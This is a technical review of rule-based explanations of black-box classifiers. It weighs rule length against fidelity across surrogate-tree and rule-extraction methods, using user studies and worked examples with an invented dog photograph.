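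Two rules of the same length may differ a great deal in difficulty because of the content of their conditions. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage et al., 2019) found that newly defined concepts affected people's performance more than repeated terms did. Unlike "face visible", the condition "segment 3 visible" uses a newly defined term, which a reader has to look up in the picture.

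Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, found that people predicted an algorithm's output correctly 85% of the time when its underlying concept was available (it came readily to mind), compact (it formed a single idea) and aligned (people applied it as the algorithm did). Accuracy was 54% when it did not meet all three criteria. They found no evidence that compactness helped without the other two. This suggests that removing conditions from a path rule will do little good if the remaining ones refer to fragments that a reader would never think of.

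None of these researchers set out to compare positive conditions with negative ones. Renard and colleagues warn that negations are hard to understand, which is plausible but rests on their judgement. Whether they are right matters for images, because four of the eight conditions in the Labrador rule require a segment to be hidden.

### Longer rules can seem more plausible

A longer rule may be harder to use but more convincing. In *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020) collected about 3,000 judgements of rules from crowd workers. They found no strong preference for short rules and, in some subject areas, a weak preference for longer ones. They connect this with the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a general one that includes it.

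People can be right to prefer a longer path rule. A path rule gives the probability of a class once its conditions hold, and adding a condition can raise that probability. In the invented three-segment photograph, adding "coat visible" to "face visible AND ball hidden" raises the probability of Labrador from 0.78 to 0.96. The conjunction fallacy concerns the probability that several things are all true, which can never rise when another is added.

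The preference for rules with extra conditions causes trouble when those conditions are redundant. Izza and colleagues showed that paths in decision trees often contain redundant conditions. If these make a rule more convincing, the reader's added confidence comes only from the order in which the tree tested its features. Plausibility ratings can't reveal this because they measure how willing people are to accept a rule, whether or not it is true.

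### Understanding, preference and trust

People can predict a model well without being able to state its rule. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) compared four groups on a task with time series (measurements in order of time). The groups received explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Afterwards, participants described the AI's decision rule in their own words. The rule was described correctly by 14 people in the 100% group, 17 in the 85% group, four in the 70% group and two in the 55% group.

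Of the 14 people in the first group who got the rule right, 12 had predicted at least 80% of the AI's outputs. In the second group, the link between stating the rule and predicting the output was weaker. In both groups, people who described the rule wrongly had prediction scores ranging from low to high. A few sentences may be too little space to describe a rule for unfamiliar data. Asking people to restate a path rule would be an even poorer test of understanding, since they could repeat the text without knowing how to apply it.

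In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) simplified formulas such as one that multiplied 42 features together to predict loan defaults. They turned these into shorter formulas, sentences listing which features should be high or low, and scorecards that add up points. Finance professionals and AI researchers both found the simpler forms easier to read, but the two groups differed in which form they preferred. Analysts therefore can't rely on other analysts' preferences when choosing a format for loan officers.

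Warranted trust is the hardest of the four to measure, and the closest evidence is a case study. Bastani and colleagues described their diabetes classifier to three physicians, who at first found the approach reasonable. The physicians then saw the surrogate tree, which gave a low risk to many patients over 50 with high cholesterol who also had a fungal nail infection, abdominal pain or certain other problems. None of these problems is known to protect against diabetes.

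The physicians suggested that such patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received advice that lowered their risk. The data supported this, because patients in the same age and cholesterol group had a higher risk of diabetes if they had no previous visit. The tree therefore gave the physicians a good reason to trust the classifier less, since a clinic that used the classifier to decide who needs preventive care might have withdrawn that care from patients whose risk was low only because they were receiving it.

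The case study doesn't show how often readers would miss such a flaw, or how often they would object to something harmless. Bastani and colleagues suggest that the black box is probably free of serious bias if the tree approximates it well and experts approve of the tree's reasoning. However, a tree with high overall fidelity can still contain an inaccurate rule, and an expert may approve a rule because it sounds medically sensible. To measure warranted trust, researchers could plant flaws in some black boxes but not others, then count how many of each kind readers reject.

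### Whether a picture solves the problem of length

*LIMETREE* claims that rules about images and text "will always be comprehensible, no matter their length". Sokol and Flach reason that a rule can't have more conditions than the image has segments or the text has words, and that the analyst can display it as the image with segments covered or the text with words removed. They accept that long rules about tables may be incomprehensible, because they can't be displayed this way.

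The first reason is weak, since a photograph with 40 segments allows a rule with 40 conditions. Sokol and Flach expect few segments because each should show something a person can recognise, but that depends on how the analyst divides the picture.

The second reason is better. People don't read a picture one segment at a time, so a dog with a black patch over the ball may be as easy to take in whether the analyst used eight segments or 16. But this only means people can see what the conditions are. Sokol and Flach concede that it is generally hard to understand from a rule how each condition affects the prediction, and showing the rule as a picture doesn't make this easier.

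The invented photograph shows what is missing. Its highest-probability rule for Labrador is a picture with the coat and face visible and the ball hidden. The black box responds very differently to changes in the three segments:

| Change to the picture | Probability of Labrador |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96 |
| Hide the coat | 0.60 |
| Hide the face | 0.20 |
| Show the ball | 0.08 |

Someone who sees only the first picture can't tell that the ball matters more than twice as much as the coat. They may guess from what they would look for in a dog, but the black box may not use the same features. The analyst could print these probabilities next to the picture, which takes one query per condition, but the list would still leave out the effect of changing two segments together.

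Shortened text also leaves no trace of a deleted word. If the original is "the food was not good" and the rule requires "not" to be absent, readers see "the food was good". Without the original sentence, they can't tell that the rule contains a negative condition. Crossing the word out would solve this. A black patch at least shows that something is missing, though not what it was.

An experiment could test the claim by showing the same rules to different groups as a formula, a sentence or a covered picture. Each rule would specify every segment, and the number of segments would rise from 4 to 8, 16 and 32. The researchers wouldn't need a complete tree, because such a rule describes one picture and takes one query to check. Participants without technical training would pick out the picture that satisfies the rule and predict whether the probability would rise, fall or stay about the same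 if one segment changed. The researchers would also record how long people took and how easy they found the tasks.

A fourth group would see only the original photograph and its probability, because people can guess many answers from knowing what dogs look like. For the same reason, some photographs should show cases where the black box relies on something unexpected, such as the background.

If *LIMETREE*'s claim is right, people shown pictures should do about as well with 32 segments as with four, while people shown formulas should be slower and make more mistakes with 32. If pictures convey the conditions but not their effects, people shown pictures should find the matching picture easily but predict the effect of a change no better than people who saw no rule. If each person answered one question, each group would need about 330 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between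 65% and 75% correct at the usual 5% significance level.

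## What a shorter rule costs

A shorter rule covers more inputs, and the black box may treat those inputs very differently. The invented photograph with a coat, a face and a ball shows how much accuracy each condition buys. As the tree grows from no splits to three levels, the path to its best Labrador leaf changes as follows:

| Conditions | Versions covered | Rule's value | Black box's range | Rule's error | Tree's error |
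|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.26 | 0.02 to 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.102 |
| Ball hidden | 4 | 0.465 | 0.10 to 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.059 |
| Face visible, ball hidden | 2 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.009 |
| Coat visible, face visible, ball hidden | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

The rule's error is the root-mean-square difference between its value and the black box's outputs for the versions the rule covers. The tree's error is the mean squared error over all eight versions.

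The tree's error falls at every step, but the rule's does not. Adding "ball hidden" cuts the tree's error by 42% and slightly increases the rule's, from 0.32 to 0.34. The split sends the four versions with a visible ball, which all have low probabilities, to another leaf. The black box's probabilities vary most among the versions that remain. A split never raises the average error across the two new leaves, but one leaf can be less uniform than the group it came from.

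The second condition is the one most worth adding, since it nearly halves the rule's error. The third removes the remaining error, but the rule then describes only one picture, which the analyst has already queried. An analyst who accepts an error of 0.2 can stop at two conditions, while one who accepts only 0.1 needs all three. The analyst can also keep the two-condition rule and state only its lower bound, 0.60.

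In a photograph, each condition halves a rule's coverage because every segment is either visible or hidden. With eight segments, a rule with five conditions covers eight of the 256 versions. In a table, a threshold can exclude any share of the rows, so an extra condition may reduce coverage much less.

### LIMETREE's losses

*LIMETREE* measures the same exchange on real classifiers. Sokol and Flach compared LIME's linear surrogates with basic trees, complete trees and trees with overridden leaves, where the black box's output for the minimal point replaces the average. They used five data sets:

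| Data set | Inputs explained | Classes | Black box | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,659 photographs | 1,000 | Inception v3 | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,714 small images | 10 | ResNet 56 | 94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9,665 small images | 100 | RepVGG | 77% |
| Wine | 36 rows, 13 features | 3 | Logistic regression | 93% |
| Forest Covertypes | 2,500 rows, 54 features | 7 | Neural network | 86% |

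The accuracies for the last two are balanced, meaning every class counts equally. For each input, Sokol and Flach explained the three classes the black box rated most probable. The next table gives the average loss, which is the weighted mean squared difference between surrogate and black box, in thousandths. Each cell lists the losses for the first, second and third class.

| Data set | LIME | Basic tree, 66% of full depth | Overridden leaves | Complete tree |
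|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 36.7 / 11.4 / 6.3 | 6.0 / 2.4 / 1.3 | 6.4 / 2.5 / 1.6 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.4 / 39.1 / 25.7 | 21.7 / 12.8 / 8.9 | 27.7 / 16.9 / 11.0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.3 / 9.7 / 5.6 | 5.9 / 2.4 / 1.4 | 6.6 / 2.6 / 1.6 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Wine | 29 / 14 / 20 | 8 / 3 / 7 | 554 / 235 / 373 | 7 / 3 / 6 |
| Forest Covertypes | 59 / 51 / 13 | 6 / 5 / 2 | 456 / 188 / 57 | 6 / 5 / 2 |

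The trees with overridden leaves were at 75% of full depth for images and at full depth for tables. *LIMETREE* also reports combined losses for the top two and top three classes, but these add no information because they equal half the sum of the separate losses, to within rounding.

The basic tree has a lower error than LIME in every comparison. For the top class on ImageNet, the typical error is about 0.19 with LIME and 0.08 with the tree. More features could not have helped LIME, because Sokol and Flach had turned off its feature selection, so each linear surrogate already used all the features. A tree can make the effect of one segment depend on another, which a weighted sum cannot do.

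*LIMETREE* describes this as better fidelity at two thirds of LIME's complexity, which is true only of a single path. For a photograph with eight segments, LIME gives eight weights. A tree of depth five has at most five conditions per path, but it can have 32 leaves, so the whole tree can take much longer to read than LIME's explanation even though a single rule is shorter. A single path can also be long, since two thirds of full depth is about nine conditions for Wine and 36 for Forest Covertypes.

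The losses vary widely around their averages. For the top class on ImageNet, the basic tree's loss has a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 6.1, so some photographs need considerably longer rules than others for the same accuracy.

Extra depth helps more on images than on tables. On images, the last third of the depth removes all the remaining error. On Wine, it reduces the loss for the top class only from 8 to 7, and on Forest Covertypes the loss stays at 6. The error left on these tables comes from rows that have the same binary values but get different probabilities, so longer rules cannot remove it.

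### Why overridden leaves need more depth

The loss of accuracy from overriding the averages is largest in shallow trees, whose leaves hold many different inputs:

| Levels of splits | Basic tree | Overridden leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.102 | 0.133 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

These are mean squared errors for Labrador in the invented photograph. With one split, the overridden leaf for a hidden ball assigns 0.96 to all four versions, although the black box gives one of them only 0.10, so the tree has a higher error than a single leaf. More splits leave fewer inputs in each leaf, so the minimal point becomes more typical of the other inputs in its leaf.

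This is why, on images, the overridden trees need three quarters of full depth to come close to the basic trees at two thirds. Even then, their loss is slightly higher in every cell. With eight segments, the difference is about one condition (six instead of five), so each rule covers four versions instead of eight. In return, the overridden trees give a value that is exactly right for the smallest change.

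The method fails on tabular data even at full depth. The overridden trees have losses of 0.554 and 0.456 for the top class, while a surrogate that always answered 0.5 would have a loss of at most 0.25 for any one class. Sokol and Flach explain that each minimal point represents many different rows, so the output for one row does not suit the others.

That cannot be the whole explanation. If the overriding value came from a row drawn at random from the same leaf, the expected loss would only double, from 7 to about 14 on Wine. For the loss to reach 554, the classifier must give the rows used for overriding very different probabilities from the rows that trained the tree. The inverse mapping is probably the cause. It builds a new row from ones and zeros column by column, so the row may look nothing like the samples near the original. Overriding with an actual sample from each leaf might therefore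 lower the loss, though it would still be worse than using the average.

### Leaving some cases unexplained

One way to keep rules short and precise is to explain only the inputs for which such rules exist. SRules, which Parrón Verdasco and García-Cuesta (2024), in *An Interpretable Rule Creation Method for Black-Box Models based on Surrogate Trees*, introduced for ensembles, works as follows:

1. Rank the features by their importance to the ensemble.
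2. Build a binary tree that tests the most important feature at the root, the next one on the second level, and so on.
3. Keep a branch only if a chi-squared test finds that its last split changes the class frequencies significantly.
4. Give each remaining branch its most common class, and discard it if its precision is below a threshold, such as 0.90 or 0.95.
5. Where a general rule contains a more specific one, drop the specific rule.

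There is no default rule, so an input that satisfies none of the rules gets no explanation. A recursive version runs the procedure again on the inputs left over.

On six data sets and four types of ensemble, SRules produced an average of 10.8 rules covering 60% of cases. The recursive version covered 73% with 16.7 rules. Coverage varied widely. With random forests, it was 93% for data on divorce and 35% for heart scans. On one chess data set with CatBoost, which combines many trees, about three rules covered 49% of positions with an F1 score of 99.5%. Covering 90% took 16 rules and lowered the score to 96.8%.

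These scores apply only to the covered cases, which were easy for SRules to classify. They also measure agreement with the true classes, not with the ensemble. With CatBoost, the rules had an average F1 of 93.0% and the ensemble 65.8%, so the rules cannot be a close description of the ensemble. SRules takes its feature ranking from the ensemble but assigns classes from the training data, so it loses fidelity as well as coverage.

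An analyst could apply the same idea to a surrogate tree by reporting only the leaves whose values are close to all the black box's outputs in that leaf. In the invented four-leaf tree, a limit of 0.05 on the difference keeps three leaves, which cover six of the eight versions. It removes the leaf with the highest probability of Labrador. A precision filter is therefore a poor choice for someone who wants to know what most favours a class, unless the tree can split that leaf further.

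### Choosing from several trees

A single tree has to use the same splits for every class and every input. In *Confident Interpretations of Black Box Classifiers*, Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek (2021) avoid this restriction with STACI (Surrogate Trees for A posteriori Confident Interpretations), which fits several trees, each built to overestimate one class. According to a description by Télécom Paris, STACI picks the explanation for each input that best combines four properties: it agrees with the black box, has few conditions, applies to many data points, and covers points that all have the same label. In STACI, "confident" refers to the last property, which is closer to precision than to predicted probability.

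A tree that overestimates one class can give short, precise rules for the other. Suppose a tree for loan decisions labels every doubtful case "approve". Its rules for "approve" are broad and include some applicants whom the black box rejects, but its rules for "deny" cover only clear cases, so they can be short and still precise. A second tree that overestimates "deny" has precise rules for "approve". With both trees, a clear case on either side can get a short rule, whereas one balanced tree would need extra conditions to separate the doubtful cases from the rest.

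Radulovic and colleagues report that STACI beat competing methods on these properties and that users preferred its explanations. This preference does not show that the users understood the black box better.

STACI gives up having a single model behind all the explanations. In the loan example, a borderline applicant can satisfy a rule for "approve" in the first tree and a rule for "deny" in the second, and the selection step determines which one the applicant sees. Two applicants with similar data may also get rules from different trees, and those rules may not be consistent. The deliberate bias would also be a problem for predicted probabilities, because a tree that overestimates a class would tend to overstate its probability.

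### Setting a price for each condition

Other methods, such as BETA (2017), combine length and faithfulness in one objective and use an algorithm to balance them. The same researchers developed the approach further in MUSE, described in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019). MUSE's explanations have two levels. An outer condition defines a group, such as patients who smoke and do not exercise, and inner rules give the black box's classifications for people within that group.

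MUSE chooses a set of rules R from a list of candidates by maximising

λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + λ₃f₃(R) + λ₄f₄(R) + λ₅f₅(R)

The five terms reward R for having few conditions (f₁), using different features in the outer and inner conditions (f₂), having rules that rarely overlap (f₃), covering many cases (f₄) and seldom disagreeing with the black box (f₅). The weights λ set the importance of each term. Fixed limits also apply to the number of rules, the number of groups and the length of the longest condition.

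The weights determine how rule length, coverage and agreement trade off. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for each condition, 0.1 for each lost case and 1 for each disagreement. Adding a condition to a rule removes 25 disagreements, but the rule then covers 100 fewer cases. This removes 25 penalty points and adds 10 + 10 = 20, so the longer rule is better, other things being equal. If the penalty for each condition were 20 points, the change would add 30 points and the shorter rule would be better. The user can choose the weights directly or by cross-validation.

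Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, so MUSE uses a local search that guarantees roughly one fifth of the best possible score. This guarantee is weak because MUSE subtracts each penalty from a very large constant to keep the terms positive. A set with no rules has no penalties, so with equal weights it scores close to the maximum and would satisfy the guarantee. Only experiments can show whether the search finds good rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues report that on data about bail decisions, school graduation and depression, MUSE's explanations were much less complex than those of competing methods and still had high fidelity.

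When the limits are tight, fidelity falls, because the search cannot exceed them even if another rule would remove many disagreements. Users can also choose the features that define the groups, such as exercise and smoking. This makes the explanation more relevant to them but rules out groups that might have matched the black box better. MUSE works with classes, so a version for probabilities would have to replace the count of disagreements with a squared error.

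### Rules that have to be added up

An ensemble of trees is usually more accurate than one tree, and its paths can also serve as rules, but it has far too many of them. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) gives an example that predicts household income from US survey data. An ensemble of 500 trees of depth six has 500 × 64 = 32,000 rules and explains 55% of the variation in income on new data, compared with 28% for a single tree with four rules. The paper's method selects ten rules from the ensemble and explains 50%, which keeps about four fifths of the ensemble's gain over the single tree.

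Earlier methods, such as FIRE, could reduce the number of rules but not their length. The new method can also end a rule at any node on a path. It gives each chosen node i in tree t a weight w and minimises

½ ‖y − Σ Mᵢᵗwᵢᵗ‖² + (1/2γ) Σ (wᵢᵗ)²  subject to  Σ aᵢᵗzᵢᵗ ≤ K

Here y holds the values to predict, and Mᵢᵗ holds the node's average for every case that reaches it and 0 for the rest. The second term penalizes large weights, and γ controls how strongly. The variable zᵢᵗ is 1 if a rule ends at the node and 0 otherwise. If a rule ends at a node, no other rule may end below it.

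The attribute aᵢᵗ determines what the budget K limits. If it is 1 for every node, K limits the number of rules. If it is the node's depth, K limits the total number of conditions, so a budget of 12 allows three rules with four conditions each, six rules with two each, or a mix of long and short rules. Liu and colleagues recommend solving the problem for a range of budgets. On a wind data set, accuracy rose steeply up to 16 rules and barely improved after that.

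The rules from this method can't be read on their own, because the prediction is a weighted sum and an input may satisfy several rules. A reader can't work out the probability from "IF face visible AND ball hidden THEN add 0.3" alone. The method also needs access to the trees inside the ensemble, and in these examples it predicts the actual outcome rather than the ensemble's output. To use it for a black box, an analyst could first fit an ensemble to the black box's probabilities and then extract rules from that ensemble.

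### Short paths with long conclusions

*Interpreting Random Forests* compares 12 ways of simplifying random forests on 11 simulations and 67 benchmark data sets, and shows how differently they make this trade-off. Where possible, each leaf had to hold at least 10% of the training cases, which limits a tree to ten leaves.

For numerical outcomes, a method called SLIM matched the forest's predictions most closely on 23 of the 28 benchmark data sets. SLIM has few splits, but each leaf contains a linear formula instead of a single number. The invented photograph shows why this works. After one split, the best linear formula for the leaf without the ball gives this rule:

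IF ball hidden THEN Labrador = 0.035 + 0.63 if the face is visible + 0.23 if the coat is visible

The rule with the formula is wrong by 0.065 for each of the four versions it covers, while the path rule with two conditions is wrong by 0.18 and covers only two. The formula also shows that the face matters more than the coat, which an ordinary path rule cannot show. However, the conclusion is no longer a single probability, and counting splits does not measure the conclusion's length. Like any linear surrogate, SLIM can also give values below 0 or above 1.

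At the other extreme, ART builds a small tree whose splits resemble those of the forest. It was the most compact method throughout, with two to five splits in the simulations, but it was among the less faithful methods for numerical outcomes. Longer models were not always more faithful, because extra length improves fidelity only if the fitting procedure optimizes for it. MRT picks the most typical tree in the forest and keeps it whole. In one simulation that tree had 671 splits but matched the forest's predictions worse than any other method. It came closest to the forest in the variables it used, which was its designers' goal.

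inTrees, which selects rules from the forest's own paths, had the best average rank for agreement with the forest's predicted classes. Two kinds of surrogate tree fitted to the forest's predictions came next, and an ordinary classification and regression tree did best on the largest data sets. These results are ranks, so they do not measure how much agreement a user loses by choosing a smaller model.

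### Fewer rules or shorter ones

Obregon (2026), in *RCProb*, gives amounts instead of ranks. His method extends RuleCOSI+, which merges the rules from an ensemble's trees into one ordered list. For random forests, the averages over 23 data sets were:

| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Agreement with the forest | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefragTrees | 3.2 | 4.9 | 76% | 0.66 |
| inTrees | 14.9 | 2.6 | 88% | 0.72 |
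| RCProb | 20.0 | 4.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| RuleCOSI+ | 35.8 | 3.4 | 91% | 1.90 |

Going from three rules to 15 adds 12 percentage points of agreement, and going from 15 to 20 adds only about three more. RCProb needs far fewer rules than RuleCOSI+ for about the same agreement, but each rule has one more condition on average. The total number of conditions still falls from 149 to 112, so RCProb is better for someone who reads the whole list but worse for someone who reads a single rule. As in any ordered list, each rule also has the unprinted condition that no earlier rule applies.

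The main purpose of RCProb is to improve the probabilities attached to the rules. In RuleCOSI+, 73% of the rules for random forests state a probability of exactly 1, often because a few training cases happened to share a class. RCProb replaces that share with

p̂ = λ·p_NB + (1 − λ)·p̃, where λ = N / (N + 50) and p̃ = (N꜀ + τq) / (N + τ)

N is the number of training cases that satisfy the rule, N꜀ is how many of them have class c, and q is the ensemble's estimate for that region. The strength τ is 5, or N if N is smaller. The other estimate, p_NB, combines the evidence from each condition as if the conditions were independent. Suppose all five cases that satisfy a rule have class c, q is 0.80 and p_NB is 0.70. Then p̃ = (5 + 4)/10 = 0.90, λ = 0.09, and the rule's confidence is 0.88 instead of 1.

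Apart from any default rule, none of RCProb's rules gives a probability of exactly 1. Its log-loss, which penalises a low probability for the class that actually occurs, was lower than RuleCOSI+'s by a median of 72% for random forests and 62.5% for gradient-boosting ensembles. Much of that difference comes from a few extreme errors. Obregon replaces a probability of 0 with 10⁻¹⁵, so a rule that is certain and wrong has a log-loss of 34.5. One such error in every 18 cases is enough to produce RuleCOSI+'s average of 1.90. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Brier score, a squared error that penalises such mistakes less heavily.

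As N grows, the formula gives more weight to p_NB and less to the observed share, although a larger sample makes that share more reliable. If 900 of 1,000 cases have the class and p_NB is 0.99 because the conditions overlap, the formula gives about 0.99, although 0.90 would almost certainly be closer to the true probability. Obregon finds that RCProb is not better at every level of support, but its advantage is clear for the sparsest rules. In the random forest tests, for rules that applied to fewer than ten new cases, the stated probability was too high by an average of 0.13 with RCProb and 0.19 with RuleCOSI+.

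These probabilities describe how often the class is correct, not what the ensemble outputs. For a surrogate tree, a similar correction would pull a small leaf's average towards its parent's. This could reduce the upward bias in the highest leaf value when new queries are impractical.
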